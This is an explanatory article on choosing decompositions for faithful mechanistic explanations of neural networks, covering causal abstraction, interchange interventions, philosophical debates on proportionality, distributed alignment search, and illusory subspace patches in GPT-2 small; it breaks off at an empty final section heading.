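# Choosing the right decomposition for faithful explanations of AI model behaviour

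## What a faithful explanation of a model requires

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a fixed number called a weight, adds the results and usually applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights. A unit's activation is the number it produces for a particular input. A language model is a large network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. A network's behaviour is its mapping from inputs to outputs, so two networks with different weights have the same behaviour if they always give the same output for the same input.

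Researchers who have a network's weights can compute each activation exactly and overwrite any of them, but they still need an explanation of the network's behaviour that is short enough to understand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to provide one by describing the algorithm that a trained network carries out. Any such explanation rests on a decomposition, a division of the computation into parts or variables. The parts might be single units, groups of units, whole layers, or patterns across many units. Networks do not come with labelled parts, so researchers have to choose a decomposition, and an explanation built on a poor choice can predict every output correctly and still misdescribe how the network computes them.

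### Same outputs, different steps

To make an explanation precise enough to test, researchers often write it as a causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that sets the variable's value based on the values of the others. A thermostat is a simple example. Its variables are the room temperature, the chosen setting and whether the heater is on, and the heater's mechanism switches it on when the temperature is below the setting. A network is also a causal model, with activations as variables and weighted sums as mechanisms. An explanation of the network is a second, much smaller causal model, called the high-level model, whose variables a person can name and keep in mind.

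Two sorting procedures show why matching outputs are not enough to establish which high-level model is right. Bubble sort moves through a list from left to right, compares each number with the next, and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. It repeats this until a full pass makes no swaps. Selection sort finds the smallest number and swaps it with the number in first place, then finds the smallest of the rest and swaps it with the number in second place, and so on. Both turn 3, 4, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3, 4, and their results match on every other list too. After one pass, though, bubble sort has produced 3, 2, 1, 4 and selection sort has produced 1, 4, 2, 3.

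Suppose somebody swaps the first two numbers at that moment. Bubble sort goes back to the start on every pass, so it corrects the order and ends with 1, 2, 3, 4. Selection sort never returns to the first position, so it ends with 4, 1, 2, 3.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model for the same inputs. It is mechanistically faithful, which they call explanatorily faithful, if its intermediate steps also match the model's own. They define the degree of explanatory faithfulness over a range of inputs by how closely the intermediate values that the explanation implies at each layer match the model's activations there. An explanation can therefore be faithful on some inputs and not on others. The explanation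 is meant to match an idealised account of the model in terms of its learned internal structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each model has exactly one such account, but other researchers dispute this.

Some well-known methods explain only a model's behaviour. LIME, for instance, fits a simple model to a network's outputs for inputs close to the one being explained. Geiger and colleagues point out that it gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave identically, even if they work differently inside, and LIME's designers present this as an advantage. But it means LIME can't show whether a network runs bubble sort or selection sort, since both produce the same sorted list.

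### Reaching into the network

An interchange intervention does to a network what the meddler did to the sorting procedures. A researcher runs the network on one input, the base, while setting an internal variable to the value it takes on another input, the source. Many papers call this activation patching. The researcher then makes the matching swap in the high-level model and checks whether the two outputs agree. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which they do.

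A very small network makes the procedure concrete. Geiger and colleagues describe one that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, with three hidden units:

- unit 1 gives x₁ − x₂, or zero if that is negative
- unit 2 gives x₂ − x₁, or zero if that is negative
- unit 3 gives x₁ + x₂

The output is half the sum of the three units' values. For inputs 5 and 3, the units have values of 2, 0 and 8, so the output is 5.

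Here are two candidate explanations of a model that outputs the larger of two numbers. "Compare and copy" has one intermediate variable, whether the first number is at least as large as the second, and the model uses it to copy the larger number to the output. "Sum and gap" has two intermediate variables, the sum of the numbers and the distance between them, and the model adds these together and halves the result. Both explanations predict the correct output for every possible input.

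With 5 and 3 as the base and 1 and 4 as the source, units 1 and 2 hold 0 and 3 on the source. If we put those two values into the base run and leave unit 3 at 8, the network outputs (0 + 3 + 8) / 2 = 5.5. Under "compare and copy", the swap changes the verdict to "the second number is larger", so the output should be 3. Under "sum and gap", it changes the gap from 2 to 3, so the output should be (8 + 3) / 2 = 5.5, which matches the network.

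"Compare and copy" also fails for most other inputs. If the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 10, there are 10,000 pairs of base and source, and "compare and copy" predicts the result of the swap only in the 670 where x₁ − x₂ is the same in both. Its interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 6.7%, compared with 100% for "sum and gap". Geiger and colleagues use this network to illustrate how to simplify a model by merging its variables and values, and "compare and copy" is the simplified version they end with. The merger preserves the network's outputs but not its responses to interventions.

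This failure occurs even though anyone can tell from units 1 and 2 which number is larger on every input. Researchers often look for variables this way, by training a small predictor, called a probe, to read a concept from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore adopt stricter conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, removing that information must harm the model's performance, and inserting it where it does not belong must be able to cause the corresponding errors.

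An ablation removes or neutralises a component so that researchers can see what changes. They may set its activations to zero, replace them with an average over many inputs, add random noise, or substitute values from another input. This tests whether the network needs the component, but does not reveal how the network uses it. In the little network, setting unit 3 to zero changes the answer for 5 and 3 from 5 to 1. Researchers could conclude from this that the unit matters, but they could not tell that it holds a sum.

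Single units are often the wrong thing to swap between runs, because one unit may help represent several concepts. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small network that decides whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. Its two hidden units represent the inputs in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees, so one unit contains about 0.94 of the first input plus 0.34 of the second, and the other is also a mixture. Swapping either unit therefore affects the representation of both inputs, while swapping the activations along one of the rotated directions affects only one. A set of directions in a layer's activation space defines a subspace, which may involve many units. To intervene on a subspace, researchers rotate the activations into new coordinates, swap the relevant ones, and rotate back.

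### Causal abstraction

The idea behind all these tests fits in one equation:

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

*L* is the low-level model, which is the network, and *H* is the high-level model. The letter *i* stands for an intervention on the network, such as "the inputs are 5 and 3, and units 1 and 2 hold 0 and 3". *L* with the subscript *i* is the network with that intervention applied, and Run (which Geiger and colleagues call "Solve") gives the values of all its variables once the computation has finished. The function τ, the alignment map, converts network states into values of the high-level variables. For "sum and gap", the gap is the total of units 1 and 2, and the sum is the value of unit 3. The function ω converts interventions in the same way, so *i* becomes "the inputs are 5 and 3, and the gap is 3".

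The left side of the equation is what one gets by intervening on the network, running it and translating the result. The right side is what one gets by translating the intervention first and then running the small model. *H* is a causal abstraction of *L* when the two sides are equal for every intervention that ω covers. "Sum and gap" meets this condition exactly, whatever values one forces into the hidden units.

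Behavioural faithfulness is the special case of this equation in which *H* has only an input and an output. One cannot expect a trained network to satisfy the equation exactly, so researchers measure how closely it does, for example with interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of measure open, because a safety check on certain inputs may need a perfect match where another use does not.

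### What makes a set of variables apt

Causal abstraction can test a proposed high-level model, but it does not determine which variables to propose. Philosophers of causation have worked on that problem under the heading of aptness. In *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, McDonald treats aptness as a relation between a model, an interpretation that ties its variables to things in the world, and a situation, all relative to a purpose. A set of equations is therefore not apt for anything until someone states what the variables stand for. For neural networks, the model is the high-level model, the interpretation is the alignment map, and the situation is the network running on some range of inputs. The same small algorithm can thus be apt under one alignment map and inapt under another.

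At minimum, what the interpreted model implies about the situation must be true. The values of each variable must also exclude each other and cover all the possibilities, and different variables must be able to vary independently. Even these formal conditions depend on what one allows to vary. McDonald gives the case of a train that can take the left-hand or the right-hand track. A model may treat "the left track is occupied" and "the right track is occupied" as separate variables if there could have been a second train, but not if there can only be one, because then they rule each other out. Whether the person who switched the points caused the train's arrival depends on which of these one assumes.

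Many models of the same system can be accurate, so choosing among them requires other criteria. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, observes that researchers who describe the same system with different variables often reach different conclusions about what causes what, and he assumes that some choices of variables are better than others. His best-known criterion for the level of detail is proportionality, and the standard example comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon trained to peck only at red targets sees a scarlet target and pecks. "It pecked because the target was red" seems a better explanation than "it pecked because the target was scarlet", since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson target.

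Proportionality requires a cause to contain just enough detail for its effect. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) quotes Woodward's version, which requires an explanation to convey accurate information about the conditions under which the effect would have been different, and only that information. Suppose a pigeon that pecks at any red target pecks at a scarlet one. Explaining this by "scarlet rather than not scarlet" is inaccurate, because it implies that the pigeon would not have pecked at a crimson target. A variable with a separate value for every shade is accurate but contains too much detail, because the difference between scarlet and crimson doesn't affect the pecking. "Red rather than not red" meets both requirements.

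Franklin-Hall argues that proportionality nevertheless recommends the wrong level. A variable with just two values, scarlet and cyan, satisfies the condition if it is read literally, because the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so each value of the cause goes with its own value of the effect. The condition therefore gives no reason to prefer red. Requiring the variable to cover every circumstance in which the pigeon would or would not peck rules out scarlet-or-cyan, which omits green and crimson. But that requirement makes explanations too broad. If the pigeon also pecks when it gets food, when someone tickles its chin or when a current stimulates its cerebellum, the best explanation becomes "it saw red, or got food, or felt a tickle, or received a current". People don't normally explain things this way. An ecologist who traces a shortage of rabbits to a boom in foxes does not cite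 "foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake".

She also considers preferring causal relations that hold under many background conditions, but this does not solve the problem. Each extra route to pecking has its own conditions (the colour needs light, and the smell of food needs moving air), but one can write all those conditions into the variable itself. The resulting contrived variable still meets every requirement on the list. She attributes the problem to the theory letting almost anything count as a variable. The missing restriction would have to come from metaphysics, as a list of natural properties, or from human interests, such as a preference for features that people can actually manipulate.

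*Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* (Blanchard, 2020), the published reply, argues that this misconstrues what proportionality requires. On the theory in question, one explains an outcome by identifying interventions that would have changed it. The scarlet-or-cyan variable does this badly because it leaves out all the other colours. The giant disjunction also does it badly, because it is not specific enough to identify which factor one could have altered to stop the pigeon from pecking. "Red" identifies the factor precisely and fully captures how pecking depends on it. This seems right about the pigeon, where the target's colour is an obvious factor to start from. It helps less with a neural network, where most of the work is finding the separate factors.

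Blanchard also reports that Woodward no longer rules out surplus detail, so the variable with a value for every shade is now as good as red. David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo question proportionality in The Brains Blog's *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*. In their example, one brand of cigarettes is slightly more carcinogenic than the rest. A variable that records the brand captures more of what cancer depends on, so it is the better choice by the standard of proportionality. But a person who only wants to avoid cancer has no use for the brand and is better served by a variable that records only whether someone smokes. They conclude that the right level of detail depends in part on the asker's goals. Woodward replies in a comment on the post that proportionality is an ideal that holds other things being equal, and that a coarse variable can sometimes keep nearly everything that matters,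 as temperature and pressure do for a gas.

### Unused variables and unhelpful grain

A good decomposition of a network consists of variables the model uses, and its grain, or how finely it divides the computation, suits the behaviour to be explained. Choosing the wrong variables has different consequences from choosing the wrong grain.

An explanation is false if the model does not use the variables it names. "Compare and copy" predicts every output correctly, but it is false because the network's output depends on the size of the gap, and no step selects one of the numbers and passes it on. Interchange interventions can expose this kind of error, at least when the researcher tries the right ones.

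An explanation can have an unhelpful grain even if everything it implies is true. The extreme case is the full list of weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a complete trace of the arithmetic on a given input is always available and amounts to a formal proof that this input yields this output. It also passes the test of causal abstraction trivially, because if *H* is the network itself and τ and ω change nothing, the equation holds for every intervention. But a reader of the trace learns almost nothing about why the network behaves as it does.

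An explanation can also be too coarse, as Geiger and colleagues' bubble sort example illustrates. A description of bubble sort can leave out the individual comparisons and keep only the list after each pass, or it can leave out the passes too and keep only the unsorted and sorted lists. Both descriptions are correct, but the second is also correct for selection sort, so it doesn't show how the two procedures differ.

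Researchers disagree about whether an explanation at an unhelpful level of detail is unfaithful or lacks some other virtue. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie the choice of detail to what the interpreter wants. Someone who needs guarantees about a safety-critical system requires more detail than someone who wants to steer a model roughly in one direction. On this view, the list of weights is faithful but not concise. Causal abstraction admits both extremes of detail, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of faithfulness separates them. The trace matches the activations at every layer, while a bare mapping from inputs to outputs has no intermediate values to match and so cannot be mechanistically faithful.

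Proportionality gives a reason to think that a badly chosen grain can make an explanation unfaithful, but only if the explanation draws a contrast that implies something false. Geiger and colleagues write of Yablo's bird, which pecks at anything red, that naming one particular shade as the cause would be "misleading, if not incorrect", because it suggests that the bird would not have pecked at a different shade of red. The contrast "scarlet rather than not scarlet" does suggest this, but "scarlet rather than cyan" does not, and neither does a variable with a value for every shade. The list of weights is like that variable. Everything it implies about the effects of interventions is true, so it is hard to see what it could be unfaithful to. Those who still want to count it as a worse explanation need a separate standard, and the one researchers have most often tried to measure is description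 length.

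## Two circuits for the same matching task

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) compares two small logic circuits that, like the two sorting procedures, give the same outputs by different steps. The circuits perform a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. A participant sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs agree, that is, whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The correct answer is "yes" for two diamonds followed by two smiling faces, and also for a diamond and a square followed by a smiling face and a frowning one. It is "no" for two diamonds followed by a smiling face and a frowning one. Humans and chimpanzees have managed the task, while pigeons and other primates have not, and psychologists want to know what intermediate steps the successful species take.

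### The same answers by different steps

If we write each object as 0 or 1, the four inputs A1 to A4 have 16 possible combinations. Both circuits use a comparison called XNOR, which gives 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. The first circuit, M, compares each pair separately and then compares the results:

- B1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- B2 = XNOR(A3, A4)
- C = XNOR(B1, B2)

The second circuit, M*, also compares the first pair, but it computes the whole answer from the four inputs in a single step and copies that to the output:

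- D1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- D2 = XNOR(XNOR(A1, A2), XNOR(A3, A4))
- C = D2

No later step in M* uses D1.

On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so both circuits output 0. They also agree on the other 15 inputs. If we set the first intermediate variable to 0, as if the first pair had differed, B1 and B2 are both 0 in M, so C flips to 1. In M*, D2 still gets its value from the inputs, and the output stays at 0.

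Suppose a researcher offers M as an explanation of M*, with B1 standing for D1 and B2 for D2. Swapping D1 never changes the output of M*, but M predicts a change whenever the first pair matches in one input and not in the other, which happens in half of the 256 combinations of base and source inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 50%, no better than guessing, and swapping D2 gives the same result. A probe would not reveal the problem, because D1 perfectly records whether the first pair matches.

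### Translating one circuit into the other

The mismatch disappears if the researcher chooses different variables for M*. A translation re-divides a system into new variables without losing any information, so that one can always convert back. Geiger, Harding and Icard's translation leaves the inputs and the output alone and defines

$$B_1 = D_1, \qquad B_2 = \mathrm{XNOR}(D_1, D_2)$$

This works because the overall answer and the result for the first pair determine the result for the second. If the answer is "no" and the first pair matches, the second pair must differ. Under this translation, M* becomes exactly M.

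The cost shows up in the interventions. Setting B1 to 0 in M means overwriting one variable. To imitate that in M*, one has to fix D1 at 0 and also replace the rule for D2 with a new one, which ignores the first pair and gives 1 when A3 and A4 differ. On (1, 1, 0, 1) the new rule gives D2 = 1, so the output flips to 1, as it does in M. Setting B1 to 1 requires yet another rule, D2 = XNOR(A3, A4). (The paper's own illustration of setting B1 to 0 fixes D1 at 1, so it actually shows how to set B1 to 1.)

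The recipe also depends on which operations came before. If B2 is already set to 0, D2 no longer depends on A3 and A4, and setting B1 to 0 has to turn D2 into a constant 1. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that without these details, the operations would not behave like ordinary interventions, which can be done in either order.

Translating interventions in the other direction is also complicated. Fixing D1 at 0 is trivial in M*, but imitating it in M requires fixing B1 at 0 and rewiring B2 to depend on all four inputs, so that B2 cancels the change. The translation therefore gives no reason to prefer either set of variables. D1 and D2 are preferable because the system in question is M*, and those are the parts it has.

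### Whether M* really runs M

Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that a system runs an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of some translation of the system. M* meets this condition for M. They are inclined to think the condition is also sufficient, so on their view M* runs M. They acknowledge the widespread intuition that it doesn't, but they think this intuition is really about what makes a good explanation.

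They argue that a translation already provides everything one could ask of a causal explanation of a single, fixed behaviour. For every question of the form "what if B1 had been 0?", some operation on M* produces the answer M gives. But people rarely want to explain only a fixed behaviour. After seeing a system handle a sample of inputs, they want to know what it will do with others or after more training. Suppose a child succeeds with shapes and faces and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, we would expect the child to cope with a version of the task that uses arrows, because the arrows only need to feed into the existing comparison. An elaborate translation gives much less reason to expect this, since the variable for "the second pair matches" may not correspond to anything that new inputs would affect in the right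 way.

A fault shows the same thing on the 16 original inputs. If the part that compares the first pair jams at 0, M gives the wrong answer on the eight inputs where the first pair matches, and M* never does. Somebody who knew only that "M* runs M" would expect eight errors. Under the translation, jamming D1 is not the operation that corresponds to jamming B1, but faults and further training act on the parts a system has, so the translation has to be redone each time. M is behaviourally faithful to M*. It seems fair to call it mechanistically faithful only if one states the translation along with it, which removes much of the explanation's simplicity.

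### A network built to follow M

M needs no such help to describe a small network whose weights Geiger, Harding and Icard chose by hand. The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one output. Every unit applies ReLU, the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. The first hidden layer takes differences within each pair:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

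At most one of h₁ and h₂ is above zero, so their sum is the distance between the first two inputs, which we can call *p*. In the same way, h₃ + h₄ is the distance *q* between the last two. The four units of the second hidden layer hold ReLU(*p* − *q*), ReLU(*q* − *p*), *p* and *q*. The output unit adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p - q| - 0.99\,p - 0.99\,q\big)$$

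An output of zero means "yes", and anything above zero means "no".

For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first hidden layer holds 0, 0, 0 and 1, so *p* is 0 and *q* is 1. The second hidden layer holds 0, 1, 0 and 1. The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means "no", the correct answer.

The alignment map gives B1 the value 1 when h₁ and h₂ are equal, which happens only when both are zero, and sets B2 the same way from h₃ and h₄. One test uses (0, 1, 0, 0) as the source, where h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1. Putting those two values into the run on (1, 1, 0, 1) makes *p* and *q* both 1. The sum at the output unit is then −1.98, which ReLU turns into zero, so the answer becomes "yes". M predicts this, since B1 and B2 are now both 0. M*, with D1 standing for the same two units, wrongly predicts no change. M also predicts every other swap correctly, because the rest of the network depends on the first hidden layer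 only through *p* and *q*.

The two 0.99 weights must be negative. A revised version of the paper shows them as +0.99, but the output would then be 1.98 when both pairs differ, and the network would wrongly answer "no" on four of the 16 inputs. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, subtracts both terms in its formula for a larger version of the network. Geiger's accompanying code in *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* also subtracts them, with a weight of −0.999999.

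The weight also has to stop just short of −1. At exactly −1, the sum would be minus twice the smaller of the two distances, so one matching pair and one differing pair would give zero, which the network could not distinguish from a "yes". The larger version represents each object by two numbers. In Geiger's tests, it answered 100,000 examples correctly and gave the output that M predicts after all 2,048 interchange interventions.

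### Finding the variables in a trained network

Training does not usually produce weights this tidy. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a network with three ReLU layers on 1.92 million examples of the matching task, representing each object by a list of random numbers. The network answered every test example correctly, although the objects in those examples had not appeared in training. The researchers then asked whether it compares the two pairs separately, as M does.

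They first looked for groups of units that could represent B1 and B2. A search over groups of neighbouring units reached at most 60% interchange intervention accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Searching every possible group would have taken too long, an estimated 19 years or so for groups of 16 units in a layer of 32. A post from the Stanford AI Lab explains that researchers had until then used probes and similar tools to guess which groups were worth testing.

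Their alternative, distributed alignment search, looks for directions in a layer's activation space instead of groups of units. It finds them by learning a rotation of the layer's activations, which is a particularly simple kind of translation. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a high-level model, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates that each high-level variable will get. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.
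2. Generate training examples from the high-level model. Each consists of a base input, one or two source inputs, and the output that the high-level model gives after the swap. For instance, if the first pair matches and the second doesn't in the base, and the first pair differs in the source, then swapping B1 should turn "no" into "yes".
3. Run the network on the base and the sources as far as the chosen layer, and rotate the activations from each run.
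4. Replace the coordinates assigned to a variable in the base run with those from the source run, and leave the other coordinates as they are.
5. Rotate back, let the network finish its computation, and measure how far its output is from the one the high-level model predicts.
6. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error, by the same kind of gradual optimisation that trains networks, and repeat over many examples.

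Steps 3 to 5 amount to one formula. If *h* is the list of activations and *R* is the rotation, the altered activations are

$$h' = R^{-1}\big(P_0 R\,h_{\text{base}} + P_1 R\,h_{\text{source 1}} + P_2 R\,h_{\text{source 2}}\big)$$

where *P*₁ keeps only the coordinates assigned to B1, *P*₂ keeps those assigned to B2, and *P*₀ keeps the rest. Only *R* changes during the search. Geiger, Wu and colleagues used 640,000 examples for each high-level model, and a search took less than ten minutes.

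They tried three high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly. One is M. Another has only the comparison of the first pair as an intermediate variable and leaves the rest to the last step. The third has only the identity of the first object. These are the best interchange intervention accuracies for the network's first layer:

| Intermediate variables | Learned rotation | Closest match using whole units | Search over neighbouring units |
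|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons (M) | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| First comparison only | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Identity of first object | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The middle column of scores comes from replacing each direction of the best learned rotation with a single unit, choosing the units that contributed most. For M this gave 0.73, which beats the 0.60 from the search over neighbours, so that search had missed better groupings. Neither method tried every group, so some scattered set of units might score above 0.73. Still, 0.73 is well below the rotation's 1.00, and the rotation needed few coordinates to close most of that gap. In a layer of 16 units, it reached 0.88 with one coordinate for each variable and 0.97 with two. The perfect score used eight for each, which fills the layer.

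The table gives the best of three runs, scored on the examples that the search used to fit the rotation. Reusing these examples is less of a concern than it would be for a very flexible method, because a rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 numbers to adjust, far too few to memorise 640,000 examples. The score for M fell to between 0.51 and 0.67 in the second layer and to about 0.50 in the third, as one would expect if the later layers hold the overall answer and no longer keep the two comparisons separate, much as D2 does in M*.

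### What the rotation found

The low scores for the first object's identity suggest that the network's first layer represents the relation within a pair and not the objects. Geiger, Wu and colleagues checked this by fixing the rotation they had learned for the first comparison, then searching within its subspace for a second rotation that captured the first object's identity. The score was 0.50 or 0.51, so they found no sign that the subspace stored the object for a later step to compare.

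The same check gave a different result for BERT, an older language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". A variable for whether one word implies the other scored 100%, but a search inside its subspace for the identity of one of the words scored 97% or 98%. The apparent single judgement about two words could nearly always be split into representations of the words themselves. A perfect score for a variable therefore does not show that the network has computed it by that point, because the subspace may only hold the information needed to compute it.

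A search might also impose an algorithm on a network that doesn't run it. To test this, Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks with random weights, which answer the matching task at chance. In small networks the search could not raise the score. The score rose as they made the hidden layer much wider than the input. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, a blog post that repeats some of these tests, reports a score of 0.64 when the layer was 256 times as wide as the input. That is well short of 1.00, so random structure does not explain the result for the trained network, whose layers are no more than a few dozen units wide. But a modest score in a very wide layer is weak evidence that the network runs the algorithm.

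Later versions automated choices that the original method left to the researcher. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced boundless distributed alignment search, which learns how many coordinates each variable needs. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a second network to find where in a model to look, which otherwise required a brute-force search. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) also describes the method as allowing any learnable, invertible function in place of a rotation.

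This last change matters for the two circuits because no rotation can turn M* into M. Rotating D1 and D2 into two new coordinates would make D2 a weighted sum of them, so changing one coordinate would shift D2 by the same amount whatever the value of the other. In M, changing B1 from 0 to 1 raises the output when B2 is 1 and lowers it when B2 is 0, and a fixed shift can't do both. Under a rule that permits only rotations, the trained network therefore runs M but M* does not, which agrees with most people's intuition.

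The rule also needs justifying. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the rest of the system is more likely to be able to use variables that a simple linear operation can pick out. But they also cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's position in the size of a pattern of activations rather than its direction. A search limited to rotations could therefore miss variables that a network uses. More flexible maps would avoid this problem, but with no limit on their flexibility, almost any algorithm can be made to fit almost any network that solves the task.

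## Changing the right output through the wrong variable

Distributed alignment search can go wrong even when it is limited to a single direction. The best-studied example comes from indirect object identification, a task in which a model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The repeated name, John, is the subject, and the name that appears once, Mary, is the indirect object. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes about 91% of such sentences correctly.

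### The circuit for the task

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. At each word, the model keeps a list of 768 numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds its results to it. A layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones, and an MLP, a small network with 3,072 hidden units that processes one word at a time.

Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the task to a circuit made up mostly of attention heads. Four "S-Inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8 add a signal to the residual stream at the last word. The signal mainly means "ignore the first name" or "ignore the second name", depending on where the subject appears. "Name Mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 then use the signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the output. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found that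 it contributes little.

The order of the names has only two values, so a single direction could plausibly represent it. Suppose the base sentence begins "John and Mary went to the store, John gave" and the source begins "Mary and John went to the store, John gave". The correct answer to both is "Mary". If we swap only the order signal, the model should ignore the second name in the base, which is Mary, and answer "John".

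### A direction that mixes two units

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap like this can have the intended effect through a direction that the model does not normally use. To patch along a direction *v* of length one, a researcher measures how far the source and base activations extend along *v*, and shifts the base by the difference:

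$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + (p_{\text{source}} - p_{\text{base}})\,v$$

This changes the output as intended only if the two inputs differ along *v* and a shift along *v* can affect the output. A direction that the model uses to carry the variable has both properties. But adding a direction that has only the first property to one that has only the second can also produce a direction with both.

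Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number *x* to its output. Its three hidden units hold *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output weights are 0, 2 and 1:

$$y = 0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$$

The output comes entirely from unit 3. Unit 1 also holds *x*, but its output weight is zero, so it is causally disconnected. Unit 2 could affect the output but is dormant, because it is zero on every input.

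Now take the direction that mixes units 1 and 2 equally, *v* = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), and patch from a source *x*′ into a base *x*. The source extends *x*′/√2 along *v* and the base extends *x*/√2, so the patch adds (*x*′ − *x*)/2 to each of the two units. The hidden units become

$$\left(\frac{x + x'}{2},\; \frac{x' - x}{2},\; x\right)$$

and the output is

$$2 \cdot \frac{x' - x}{2} + x = x'$$

The output is exactly what it would be if we had replaced the variable *x*, although unit 3 still holds the old value. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the possible swaps are:

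| Swap | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Unit 1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 together | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Mixed direction | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Swapping units 1 and 2 completely leaves the output unchanged, but swapping only one direction within them changes it to 5. Swapping that direction transfers the difference in unit 1, which has no effect on the output, to unit 2, which does affect it.

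### Searching a layer outside the circuit

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small by running distributed alignment search on the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP at the last word. The MLP's output weights map the 3,072 hidden units to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions can't affect anything later in the model. For comparison, they searched the residual stream just after layer 8, which carries the S-Inhibition signal to the Name Mover heads.

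They measured success mainly by the gap between the model's scores for the two names. The average gap is about 3.5, which makes the indirect object about 33 times as likely as the subject. A patch that removes 100% of the gap makes the two names equally likely, and a patch that removes more makes the subject more likely. They also counted how often a patch switched the model's answer from the indirect object to the subject. The test sentences used names, places and templates that did not appear in training.

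| Swap | Share of gap removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the layer 8 MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

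The MLP results resemble those from the toy network. Swapping one direction removes nearly half the gap, while swapping the whole layer slightly widens it. Most of the direction's effect also depends on the part of it that cannot reach the output. The two sentence orders differ much more along that part than along the rest of the direction, as they would if the rest were close to dormant.

The residual stream direction is the success case. It keeps most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and swapping the whole residual stream has a similar effect. Every direction there can affect some later head, so Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as disconnected if it doesn't affect the three main Name Mover heads. They had also calculated, without any search, the direction that most strongly shifts those heads' attention from one name to the other. It has a cosine similarity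 of 0.78 with the direction that the search found, where identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones would score about 0.03. The S-Inhibition heads write to the direction that the search found, as expected from the circuit.

Makelov and colleagues also tested whether the MLP's weights matter. They created an MLP with random weights, searched its hidden units for a direction, and added the change that patching this direction caused in its output to the output of the real layer 8 MLP. The direction closed the gap even more than the one from the real MLP. Only this one layer was random, whereas later work aligns the task's algorithm with entirely untrained models. Still, the result is strong evidence that the search can succeed because of where the MLP is in the network, regardless of what the MLP has learned.

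Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components connected by a signal in the residual stream. An MLP reads the residual stream, so its hidden units will usually contain some trace of the signal. Its output weights can write in nearly any direction, so some combination of hidden units can produce a similar signal. A search only has to add the direction that contains the trace to the direction that produces the similar signal.

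### Factual recall and editing weights

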